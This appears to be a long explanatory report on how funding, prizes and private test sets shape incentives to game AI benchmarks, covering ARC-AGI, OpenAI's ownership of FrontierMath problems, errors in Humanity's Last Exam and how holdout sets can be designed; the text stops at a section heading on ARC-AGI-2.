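# How funding, prizes and private test sets shape the incentives for gaming AI benchmarks

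## What gaming a benchmark means and who gains from it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, and the score is often the share a system gets right. Benchmark builders usually let developers train on some of the tasks and score systems on the rest, called the test set, which should be new to the systems. A leaderboard is the public ranking of the results. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, for example, plots each system's score against its cost per task and has a separate board for results from the wider community.

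Many readers take such a score as evidence of general ability, but that inference depends on the tasks being new. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program, for example, can play well without the general intelligence a person needs to learn to play well. The tasks should also be new to the developer. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had worked out the method and written it into the code, so the result reflected the programmer's intelligence. Chollet therefore asked for tests whose tasks neither the system nor its developer has seen.

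### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Of two systems with the same starting knowledge and practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. To measure this, he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only concepts that small children have, such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles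 harder. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that such a test may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle and not intelligence as such.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions or stated goal, and are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that at launch people had solved every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in one test set-up, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores on ARC-AGI-2's hidden grid puzzles also rose, with the best entry in the foundation's yearly contest going from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal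 (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The foundation is already preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027.

### How a score can rise without the ability

Gaming a benchmark means raising a score, intentionally or not, without improving the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), for example, applies it to strategic actions that move a particular model up a leaderboard. The broader definition is more useful for judging scores, because accidental inflation misleads just as much as deliberate inflation.

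The best-known form is contamination, in which test tasks, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. For example, an educational website might reprint a benchmark's exam questions with the answers, and a developer might then train a model on a copy of the web that includes the site. The model could then repeat answers it would otherwise have had to work out.

Adaptive overfitting, in which a developer fits a system to a hidden test set using the scores from repeated submissions, does not require a leak. For example, a team might submit twenty versions of a program to a hidden test of 120 tasks, where each version would solve a quarter of such tasks in the long run. Chance typically moves a score by about four percentage points, and if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score near 32%. By keeping that version, the team gains about seven points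 without seeing any of the tasks or improving the program's ability.

In task-specific overfitting, a developer prepares a system on the same tasks used to score it. This includes training on the test, which is like contamination but deliberate, and writing software with the test tasks in view. To show how far this can go, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded moves from human players.

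Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a model for the kind of task one benchmark uses. For example, a developer can ask a model to invent new grid puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. Even if no test task has leaked, the model has then practised on so many similar puzzles that it hardly needs to adapt to the hidden ones. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to show. The team from the chip company NVIDIA that won the 2025 ARC contest used synthetic puzzles heavily without breaking any rules. But the practice undermines any claim that such a score is a sign of general intelligence.

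A score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 98.6% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long conversations. Neither score came from cheating, but a harness can also contain strategies that its programmer wrote for one benchmark, in which case part of the score reflects the programmer's work.

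### Cheating and drift

Some gaming is deliberate. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published results from different models on different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the "results were fudged a little bit".

Much of the rest looks like unintended drift. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French language models, shows how this can happen. The models' developers searched the training data of two openly documented models for questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They found exact matches for 1% of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in the data of its successor, OLMo-2. The count is rough because it includes stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" A likely cause is the filter that selects high-quality web pages for training. To test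 this, the team hid 35 benchmark questions among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with several filters. The filter used for OLMo-2's data put every hidden question from MMLU and from a school mathematics test in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only the top 5% makes such leaked questions about twenty times as common in the training data, even without thinking about benchmarks.

Some cases fall between accidental and deliberate contamination. The Gaperon developers considered removing test questions from their training data but decided against it, because they would have to compare their models with rivals whose data had not been thoroughly cleaned. They did not add test questions on purpose, but they knowingly left them in. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether contamination was accidental, tolerated or deliberate. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning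 used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model, but could not determine whether this had happened "accidentally or intentionally".

### Who gains from a high score

AI companies use benchmark scores to sell their models. A high leaderboard rank is associated with commercial adoption, and a record on a famous test is easy to advertise to customers and investors. In 2025 four leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) reported ARC-AGI results in the documents they publish with their models. Companies also contest results they dislike. In July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which it blamed the official harness for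 discarding the model's reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the Astra results suggest it had a point. ARC Prize now reports scores with both kinds of harness.

Entrants in a competition can win money and reputation. The first ARC contest, in 2020, had a prize pool of $20,000. In 2026 the organisers awarded nearly $1 million, of which roughly $450,000 went to one entrant, Yi-Chia Chen. A further $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed. ARC Prize offers prizes, computing infrastructure and public recognition in return for open publication of the methods. Rewards this large make it worthwhile to do a lot of engineering tailored to the contest's own conditions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto four graphics processors to meet the hardware limit. This work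 is legitimate and may be useful elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

Benchmark builders also want attention and funding, which come when the big laboratories report scores on their test. They want the test to stay hard too, because a saturated test loses its purpose. They may therefore be quicker than others to attribute rising scores to overfitting. Chollet and colleagues do attribute rising scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 to overfitting, but they also credit the newer models with real progress and acknowledge that they cannot say how much the overfitting helped.

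Funders may simply want a reliable measure, but a funder that sells AI models also gains a say in what the test rewards. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a firm that can spend effort on shifting a benchmark's weights towards the skills in which it is already strong. The firm gains more from that effort when the stakes attached to the score are higher and when the design is easier to influence. Critics usually cite the example of OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that the company then used to advertise its o3 model.

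Customers can lose when providers game benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates competing AI providers and measures this loss as a provider's published score minus the satisfaction its true capabilities give customers. A positive gap means the score overstated what customers got.

### When gaming pays

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Chollet observed the same thing on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, where winning programs are often too specialised to work on the real problem behind the contest. The law gives no hint of when the damage will be large or what would limit it. For that, a simple model of the incentives is more useful. Gaming pays when

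(1 − p) × R > C + p × F

where R is the reward for the higher score, p the chance of detection, C the cost of gaming and F the penalty if someone finds out. Say that a better score is worth $100,000, gaming costs $20,000 and the penalty is $50,000. At a 10% chance of detection the left side comes to $90,000 and the right to $25,000, so gaming pays handsomely. At 60% the figures are $40,000 and $50,000, and it no longer does.

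Organisers can change all four terms. The size of the prize and the prominence of the leaderboard largely set R. Keeping the tasks hidden raises C, because entrants can no longer train on them directly. Making the hidden tasks unlike the public ones or limiting how often a team may submit also raises C. Requiring winners to publish their code raises p, as does having the organisers run the tests themselves. F covers disqualification, a forfeited prize and public embarrassment. It is probably the weakest of the four against a large company, which can say the gaming was accidental, often truthfully. Drift responds to even fewer of these terms, because nobody weighs p against F when a filter lets test questions through. Keeping the tasks out of reach does help against drift.

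Competition makes matters worse, and *Gaperon* contains a small game-theoretic model of how. Each developer chooses a level of contamination c, from 0 to 1, and receives

u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

where c̄ is the average level among rivals, m the value of an edge over them, α the harm to the model's general quality, β the penalty on detection, p(c) the chance of detection at that level, and γ a fixed cost that falls only on those who contaminate at all. The rivals' level c̄ shifts the payoff by the same amount whatever the developer does, so it drops out of the decision. If m is no greater than α, nobody contaminates. If m is greater, the best level is the one at which a little more contamination would add as much expected penalty as net benefit, provided that the total gain covers γ.

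Suppose, for illustration, that m = 1, α = 0.2, β = 2, γ = 0.05 and p(c) = c². A developer's best level of gaming is then c = 0.2, where the gain before the fixed cost is 0.08, more than the fixed cost of 0.05. Every developer reasons the same way, so c equals c̄ and none gains an edge over its rivals. Each ends up with −0.17, whereas each would have had 0 if none had gamed the benchmark. Raising the fixed cost to 0.1 would be enough to stop the gaming, because the cost would then exceed the 0.08 gain.

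The Gaperon developers tried to measure the real size of these terms by deliberately contaminating one of their own models. The benefit was smaller than they expected. Test questions had to make up 16% of the data in the last phase of training before the model matched the overall score of Qwen-2-7B, a stronger model of similar size. The harm was also modest, as ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by roughly half a point. The team thinks m probably exceeds α in today's industry. This is plausible, but it depends on how much buyers and researchers value benchmark results over good writing.

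Developers can have an incentive to game benchmarks without doing so. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for gaming across many benchmarks by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that developers seemed likely to optimise for and once from the others. The first estimate was on average only 0.12 units higher on the study's capability scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison would miss any inflation that raised both groups of scores equally, and an average over many models can hide a few serious cases. Still, the result is evidence against the view that gaming explains most of the recorded progress on benchmarks.

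## Deciding who pays for the test and who writes the tasks

A company has the most room to game a benchmark when it owns the questions. OpenAI owned the questions in FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Only professional mathematicians can write such problems, so someone has to pay for many hours of their work.

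### How OpenAI came to own the problems

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes how Epoch approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

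Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath, and got it before OpenAI launched its o3 model on 20 December 2024. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch added a footnote to its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for its support. The footnote did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

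More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems and signed agreements to keep them secret. Many did not know that an AI company was paying. One contractor said that most believed only Epoch would use their work.

That contractor complained online in January 2025, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the company had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on them. Besiroglu also pointed to a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch was still putting it together, so nobody outside OpenAI could check its record score on unseen problems when the company announced it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout.

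Besiroglu said that the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing its funder earlier. But Epoch conceded in a statement that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so Epoch was responsible for not telling them that much.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. In Epoch's tests, the released model solved about 10% of the problems, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini solved 15% to 19% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

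Several ordinary differences could explain the drop from 25% to 10% without OpenAI having inflated its score. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the higher figure came from settings that gave the model a lot of computing time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which Epoch's measurement matched. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. The tests differed too, as OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have had a more powerful scaffold, or harness.

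The 25% was therefore probably a genuine result, but for a system that customers could not buy. Access to the problems still helped OpenAI. Its rivals had to ask Epoch to run the test, while OpenAI could run it privately with any settings and then choose which result to lead with.

Epoch's April test could not show whether OpenAI had kept its promise, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems. But the 10% score is evidence against the worst suspicion, that the model had memorised those solutions, because it should then have scored much higher.

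### The critics' case and the replies

The AI researcher Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Marcus thought OpenAI had staged it to look closer to artificial general intelligence than it was. He wanted the company to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly, or on new data derived from them. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to the secret payment and the privileged access that came with it and wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath.

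Part of this criticism applies whether or not OpenAI ever misused a problem. Some mathematicians might have refused to help an AI company build a benchmark for its products, or might have asked for more money, and they lost that choice.

OpenAI could have gamed FrontierMath without breaking a promise not to train on its problems. It could have run every experimental version of a model on the benchmark and kept the changes that raised the score, which would be adaptive overfitting with no limit on submissions. It could also have studied the problems and paid experts to write thousands more in the same style.

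Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, responded that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This denial is much broader than the verbal promise, and the dates make it plausible, since OpenAI announced o3 only about six weeks after Epoch published the benchmark. McAleese also stressed the value of hard, uncontaminated benchmarks, and Besiroglu made a similar point about what AI companies gain from them. That argument is good for research, because a company that spoils its own test no longer knows how good its models are, but weaker for marketing, where a high score is useful even if it is wrong.

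### What the held-out problems show

The dates do not rule out training on FrontierMath for later models, whose developers had the benchmark for a year or more. The best evidence for those models is a comparison of their scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and the problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. In a post that the journalist Roger Montti quotes, Glazer said that Epoch would choose the original holdout problems at random, so the two groups should be about equally hard. A model that had trained on the solutions would do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds.

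Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison in 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a later, harder addition.

| | Solutions OpenAI holds | Score on these | Solutions Epoch withholds | Score on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3 the difference is in the direction that cheating would produce, and on Tier 4 in the opposite direction, but Epoch found neither statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the 20 that Epoch withheld.

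These results make large-scale memorisation unlikely but do not rule out a moderate advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from roughly −5 to +25 points. The comparison also would not detect anything that raised OpenAI's scores on both groups of problems, such as tuning its harness to the answer format or training on thousands of similar problems.

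By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems (97.6%) in a corrected version of Tier 4. Anthropic has no special access to the problems, yet its Fable 5.1 model scored about 83%, so most of them can be solved without privileged access. Such access could still account for some of OpenAI's lead.

Even so, OpenAI changed a score it reported for that comparison more than once. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's launch announcement for Astra first gave Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%. OpenAI lowered this to 78% within three hours and had raised it to 83% by the next day. On a test this small, the first change amounts to four problems. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers so that they would be its best estimates. An innocent explanation is quite possible, but the changes are a good reason to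 take rival models' scores from the benchmark's builder.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but outsiders cannot confirm that it never used the problems to guide its research.

### How the terms changed

Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It did so for Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. On its web page inviting mathematicians to a problem-writing retreat in 2025, Epoch named OpenAI as the funder and said the company would have access to all but a held-out set. The holdout was also stricter. OpenAI received every problem in Tiers 1–3, though not every solution, but Epoch withheld both problem and solution for 20 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4. This matters because a company with only the problems can still pay experts to solve them.

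OpenAI keeps its exclusive access to part of Tiers 1–4 in 2026. Epoch changed the arrangement more thoroughly for its next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot with a grant, and Epoch is the benchmark's sole owner. The problems are public, but Epoch withholds the verifiers, programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Any party may buy access to the verifiers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* commits the institute to grant it uniformly and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

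Open problems have no answer key to leak. Epoch reports no percentage scores and retires each problem once somebody solves it. Although the sale of verifiers still leaves companies with unequal access, OpenAI can no longer keep its competitors out. As of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes, and might find an answer that satisfies the verifier program without solving the problem. Epoch acknowledges this risk and says it will report such cases.

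### Paying for questions that defeat the models

The way a builder chooses and rewards task writers can also distort scores, even if no company sees a task in advance. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the clearest case. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built this test of 2,500 expert-level questions with many outside contributors and offered prize money for good questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors submitted questions with answers, and several leading AI models then tried each question. The organisers rejected questions the models got right and sent the rest to human reviewers, who did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

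The rule was meant to keep the test hard, but it also lets wrong answer keys through. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The rule removes those 760 and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% of those submitted to about 21% of the 240 that remain.

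In general, if e is the share of submissions with a wrong key and m the share of sound questions that the models can answer, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − m))

This leaves out the rare cases in which a model makes the same mistake as the author. The share rises with m, so the filter does more damage as models improve. When m is 90%, errors that made up 5% of the tasks before filtering make up 34% afterward. A review that caught half of the errors before filtering would reduce that only to 21%.

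Prize money can make this worse. A contributor earns nothing for an easy question with a correct answer key but may win a prize if the key is wrong. This can happen without dishonesty, because a contributor who gets the key wrong by mistake sees the models fail and takes it as a sign that the question is hard.

Other faults get through the filter in the same way. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to revise the test, sorts the test's defects into errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution. These include questions with too little information to determine an answer, and answers that are incomplete or impossible to verify. Both faults can cause a model that knows the subject to be marked wrong. An error in the worked solution does not have this effect if the final answer is still correct, so the filter does not favour such errors.

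FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, measured how common the errors were. Its agent, Crow, compared the answers and reasoning for the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research, and independent experts also examined questions. FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, give or take 3.7 points, and blamed the incentives used to build the test. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about 50% of the answers and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also published a smaller set of checked questions.

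The audit has weaknesses too. An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, since papers contain errors and experts disagree. FutureHouse also stood to gain, because the audit showed off its agent. HLE's organisers then ran their own expert review of questions in the same fields and revised their paper. Experts disputed 18% of the answers, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides therefore differ less than the headlines suggest, though even 18% is high for an exam. Neither figure applies to the whole test, because chemistry and biology are only a small part of it.

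FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review found apparent fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% of the benchmark had errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On one problem, which Epoch had corrected in January, several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key marked them wrong because the wording did not match what its author had intended.

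Errors like these affect some uses of a score more than others. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections to FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. A test with many wrong answer keys can therefore still show which model is better at mathematics. It is a poor measure of how far models are from expert level, because a perfect scientist would score only about 71% on a test with 29% of its keys wrong.

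The best way to catch errors in an answer key is to have someone else solve each task without seeing the key. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people in two attempts or fewer, which is a good safeguard against wrong or ambiguous solutions. This check is cheap when a puzzle takes five minutes, but for a FrontierMath problem it could mean paying a second specialist for days of work, which is probably why builders of expert-level tests do too little of it. Epoch's audit suggests a cheaper method, in which AI models flag suspicious problems and people check only those. A builder could also pay contributors after the independent check instead of after models fail the task, and pay reviewers for each error they find.

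### Donations, fees and sales

OpenAI's interest in FrontierMath was easy to see once people knew it had funded the benchmark. Other ways of paying for a benchmark create their own pressures.

Epoch's funding comes mainly from donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts totalling about $48 million since 2022 from its largest donor, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. But Epoch also works for companies whose models it tests. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its clients and partners, and the OpenAI entries for 2026 include the audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch asks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidise its clients. It keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small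 stake in the industry's success.

A paid evaluation can still be honest. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result, a score of 2% on Tier 4. It also disclosed that 8 of the 48 problems had technical errors, most of which would have counted as failures. One unflattering score does not prove independence in general, but an evaluator that wanted to please its client could easily have used the errors as an excuse not to publish.

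Donations make that kind of independence easier, because an evaluator that can pay its staff without company money can afford to lose a client. ARC Prize is also a nonprofit that relies on donations. But donors have preferences too. Someone who gives because AI is advancing quickly may be more interested in a benchmark that shows fast progress, and any foundation needs to keep the public's attention to raise its next grant.

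The pressure is greater on an evaluator that depends on sales. LMArena, which ranks chatbots by user votes, sells evaluation services to companies that appear in its rankings. Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, since bond issuers pay for the ratings. This conflict can affect the results even if the evaluator falsifies nothing, because it can give its customers more data, more chances to try out unreleased variants of a model, or a say in which skills count. The rankings are worth buying only while the public trusts them, which gives the evaluator a reason to be fair. But this check works slowly, and only if outsiders can find out what the customers received.

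An evaluator can also refuse payment from AI companies. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still depends on the companies. Epoch could publish its GPT-5.4 results quickly because OpenAI had let it test the model before release, and a company can deny early access to an evaluator it dislikes. Free computing credits create the same dependence, since testing the newest models at their highest settings is expensive. An evaluator that refuses fees should therefore also disclose any early access and credits it receives.

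### Whether builders gain from hard tests

Benchmark builders have their own interest in keeping a test hard, and they sometimes reward difficulty openly. At Epoch's retreat for Tier 4, the judges for the best-problem prize considered which problems would remain unsolved by AI the longest.

ARC Prize aims to measure the remaining gap between what people find easy and what AI can do, and that gap changes with each new version of the test. When models began to master the grid puzzles, the foundation switched to games. A low score at launch is therefore a result of the design, and is weak evidence of how far AI is from general intelligence. For example, a model with a favourable harness had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3 within about six months.

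Choosing tasks because models fail them also exaggerates later progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions every time it tries. If the test's builder keeps only the questions the model fails on its first attempt, about 500 remain, and the model's score on them is 0%. On a second attempt, the same model will solve about 250 of them, raising its score to 50% without any change in the model. Real models' results vary less between attempts, but the same effect probably explains part of the first rise in scores on a test like HLE.

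There is less evidence that builders distort their results to keep a test looking hard. ARC Prize itself published the result that nearly saturated its newest benchmark, and Epoch's correction of FrontierMath raised scores, which brought that benchmark closer to saturation. AI companies also sometimes want hard tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's harder Tier 4, and a company with a leading model needs hard questions to show that it is ahead.

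Builders' interests seem to affect which tasks they write more than how they report the scores. Builders can limit this by choosing tasks for a reason other than AI's failure at them. Epoch says it picks its open problems because mathematicians care about the answers, not because the problems are hard for AI. In September 2026 it took the same approach with 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes as significant. Such a benchmark can still be too hard or too easy for current models, but its builder did not choose the tasks to produce that result.

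### The terms a builder can set

Benchmark builders have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract with a funder, and disclosure is the easiest term to ask for. Task writers should learn who is paying and who will see their work before they agree to contribute, and the first public version of the paper should include the same information. Builders should not accept a clause that lets them disclose this only with the funder's permission. Epoch needed that permission and got it just when OpenAI had a record score to announce, so readers saw the score before they could learn about the conflict of interest.

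Ownership is harder to negotiate, because a company that commissions work normally expects to own it. But the owner decides who else may use the tasks, which is how OpenAI's funding became an advantage over its rivals. The builder can instead keep ownership, license the tasks to the funder, and offer every other company the same licence at the same price. Splitting the funding among several companies would also give each less influence, although the builder may not find several willing to pay for a test their competitors can use.

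It is safest for the builder to run every test and give the funder no access to the tasks. If a funder insists on seeing some of them, the builder should draw the holdout at random, withhold both its problems and its solutions, and finish it before handing over the rest. The holdout also has to be large enough to reveal cheating. With Epoch's split of 237 shared and 53 held-out problems, a model that solves about half of them would have to score roughly 15 percentage points higher on the shared problems for the gap to be statistically significant. An even split would lower this only to about 12 points. A benchmark with a few hundred problems can therefore reveal blatant training on the test, but not small advantages.

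The contract has to limit uses of the tasks that a holdout cannot detect, so a promise not to train on them is too narrow. It should also forbid the funder from using the tasks to choose between versions of a model, tuning a harness on them, or generating synthetic data patterned on them. It should say who inside the company may see the tasks, require records of every run, and let the builder inspect those records. In the incentive model, the records raise p, the chance of detection, and a contractual penalty raises F, which would be little more than bad publicity if the funder broke a verbal promise. Enforcement would still be difficult, because an outsider can hardly trace how a researcher's knowledge of a few hundred problems shaped a model. A funder that wants its scores believed might accept these terms anyway, since OpenAI had to defend its o3 result for months without being able to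 prove that it had done nothing wrong.

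## Splitting the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets

A benchmark's builder has to publish some of the tasks, even if it keeps the rest from its funder, because researchers cannot develop a system for a kind of task they have never seen. But a task they have seen is no longer a fair test, so the ARC-AGI series divides its tasks according to who may see them.

Anyone may read the public set and train on it. In the first two versions it consists of training tasks, which teach the format, and evaluation tasks, which researchers use to test their own systems. The public set does not prevent any form of gaming. In 2024, for example, the team MindsAI trained its model on the public evaluation tasks as well as on synthetic ones. This was legitimate, but the model's score on those evaluation tasks would have been meaningless.

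ARC Prize keeps the semi-private set off the web but sends its tasks to commercial models during testing. Keeping the tasks offline prevents ordinary contamination because web crawlers can't collect them, but they can still leak through a company's servers.

Entrants and AI companies never receive the private set. In the 2025 contest, entrants submitted programs, and Kaggle ran them for up to 12 hours on four graphics processors with no internet connection. Entrants therefore could not train on the tasks in advance, and their programs could not send the tasks back to them. But this setup also excludes models that run only on their owners' servers, such as GPT or Gemini.

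Neither hidden set stops entrants from learning through repeated scores or from practising on similar puzzles.

| Number of tasks or games | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, for training | 400 | 1,000 | none |
| Public, for evaluation or demonstration | 400 | 120 | 25 |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Private | 100 | 120 | 55 |

### Version 1: the same 100 tasks for four contests

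The organisers used the same 100 private tasks in the contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, both for the running leaderboard and for the final ranking. They added the semi-private set only in mid-2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. By the end of 2024, entrants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on the private tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) warned in *ARC Prize 2024* of "a significant risk of overfitting", because each score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks. The true number may be higher, since teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some probably failed to run.

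There is little sign that this inflated the best scores much. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports how two winning programs scored on the semi-private tasks, which the contests had not used for their leaderboards. The 2020 winner scored 17% on the semi-private set and 20% on the private set. The 2024 winner scored 56% and 53.5%, respectively. With 100 tasks in each set, chance alone could easily produce either difference, whereas a program fitted closely to the private tasks should have scored much lower on the semi-private ones. However, the comparison assumes that the two sets were about equally hard, which nobody had established.

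The public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so a system that did worse on hidden tasks might have overfitted to the public ones or might have faced harder puzzles. In 2024 the organisers treated a result as overfitted if the public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 points. A system by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from overfitting.

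Many of the private tasks also needed little reasoning. No entry in 2020 scored above about 20%, but together the entries solved 49% of the tasks, all using some form of brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Keeping tasks private does not prevent this, because the search does not need to see them in advance.

### Version 2: sets of equal difficulty

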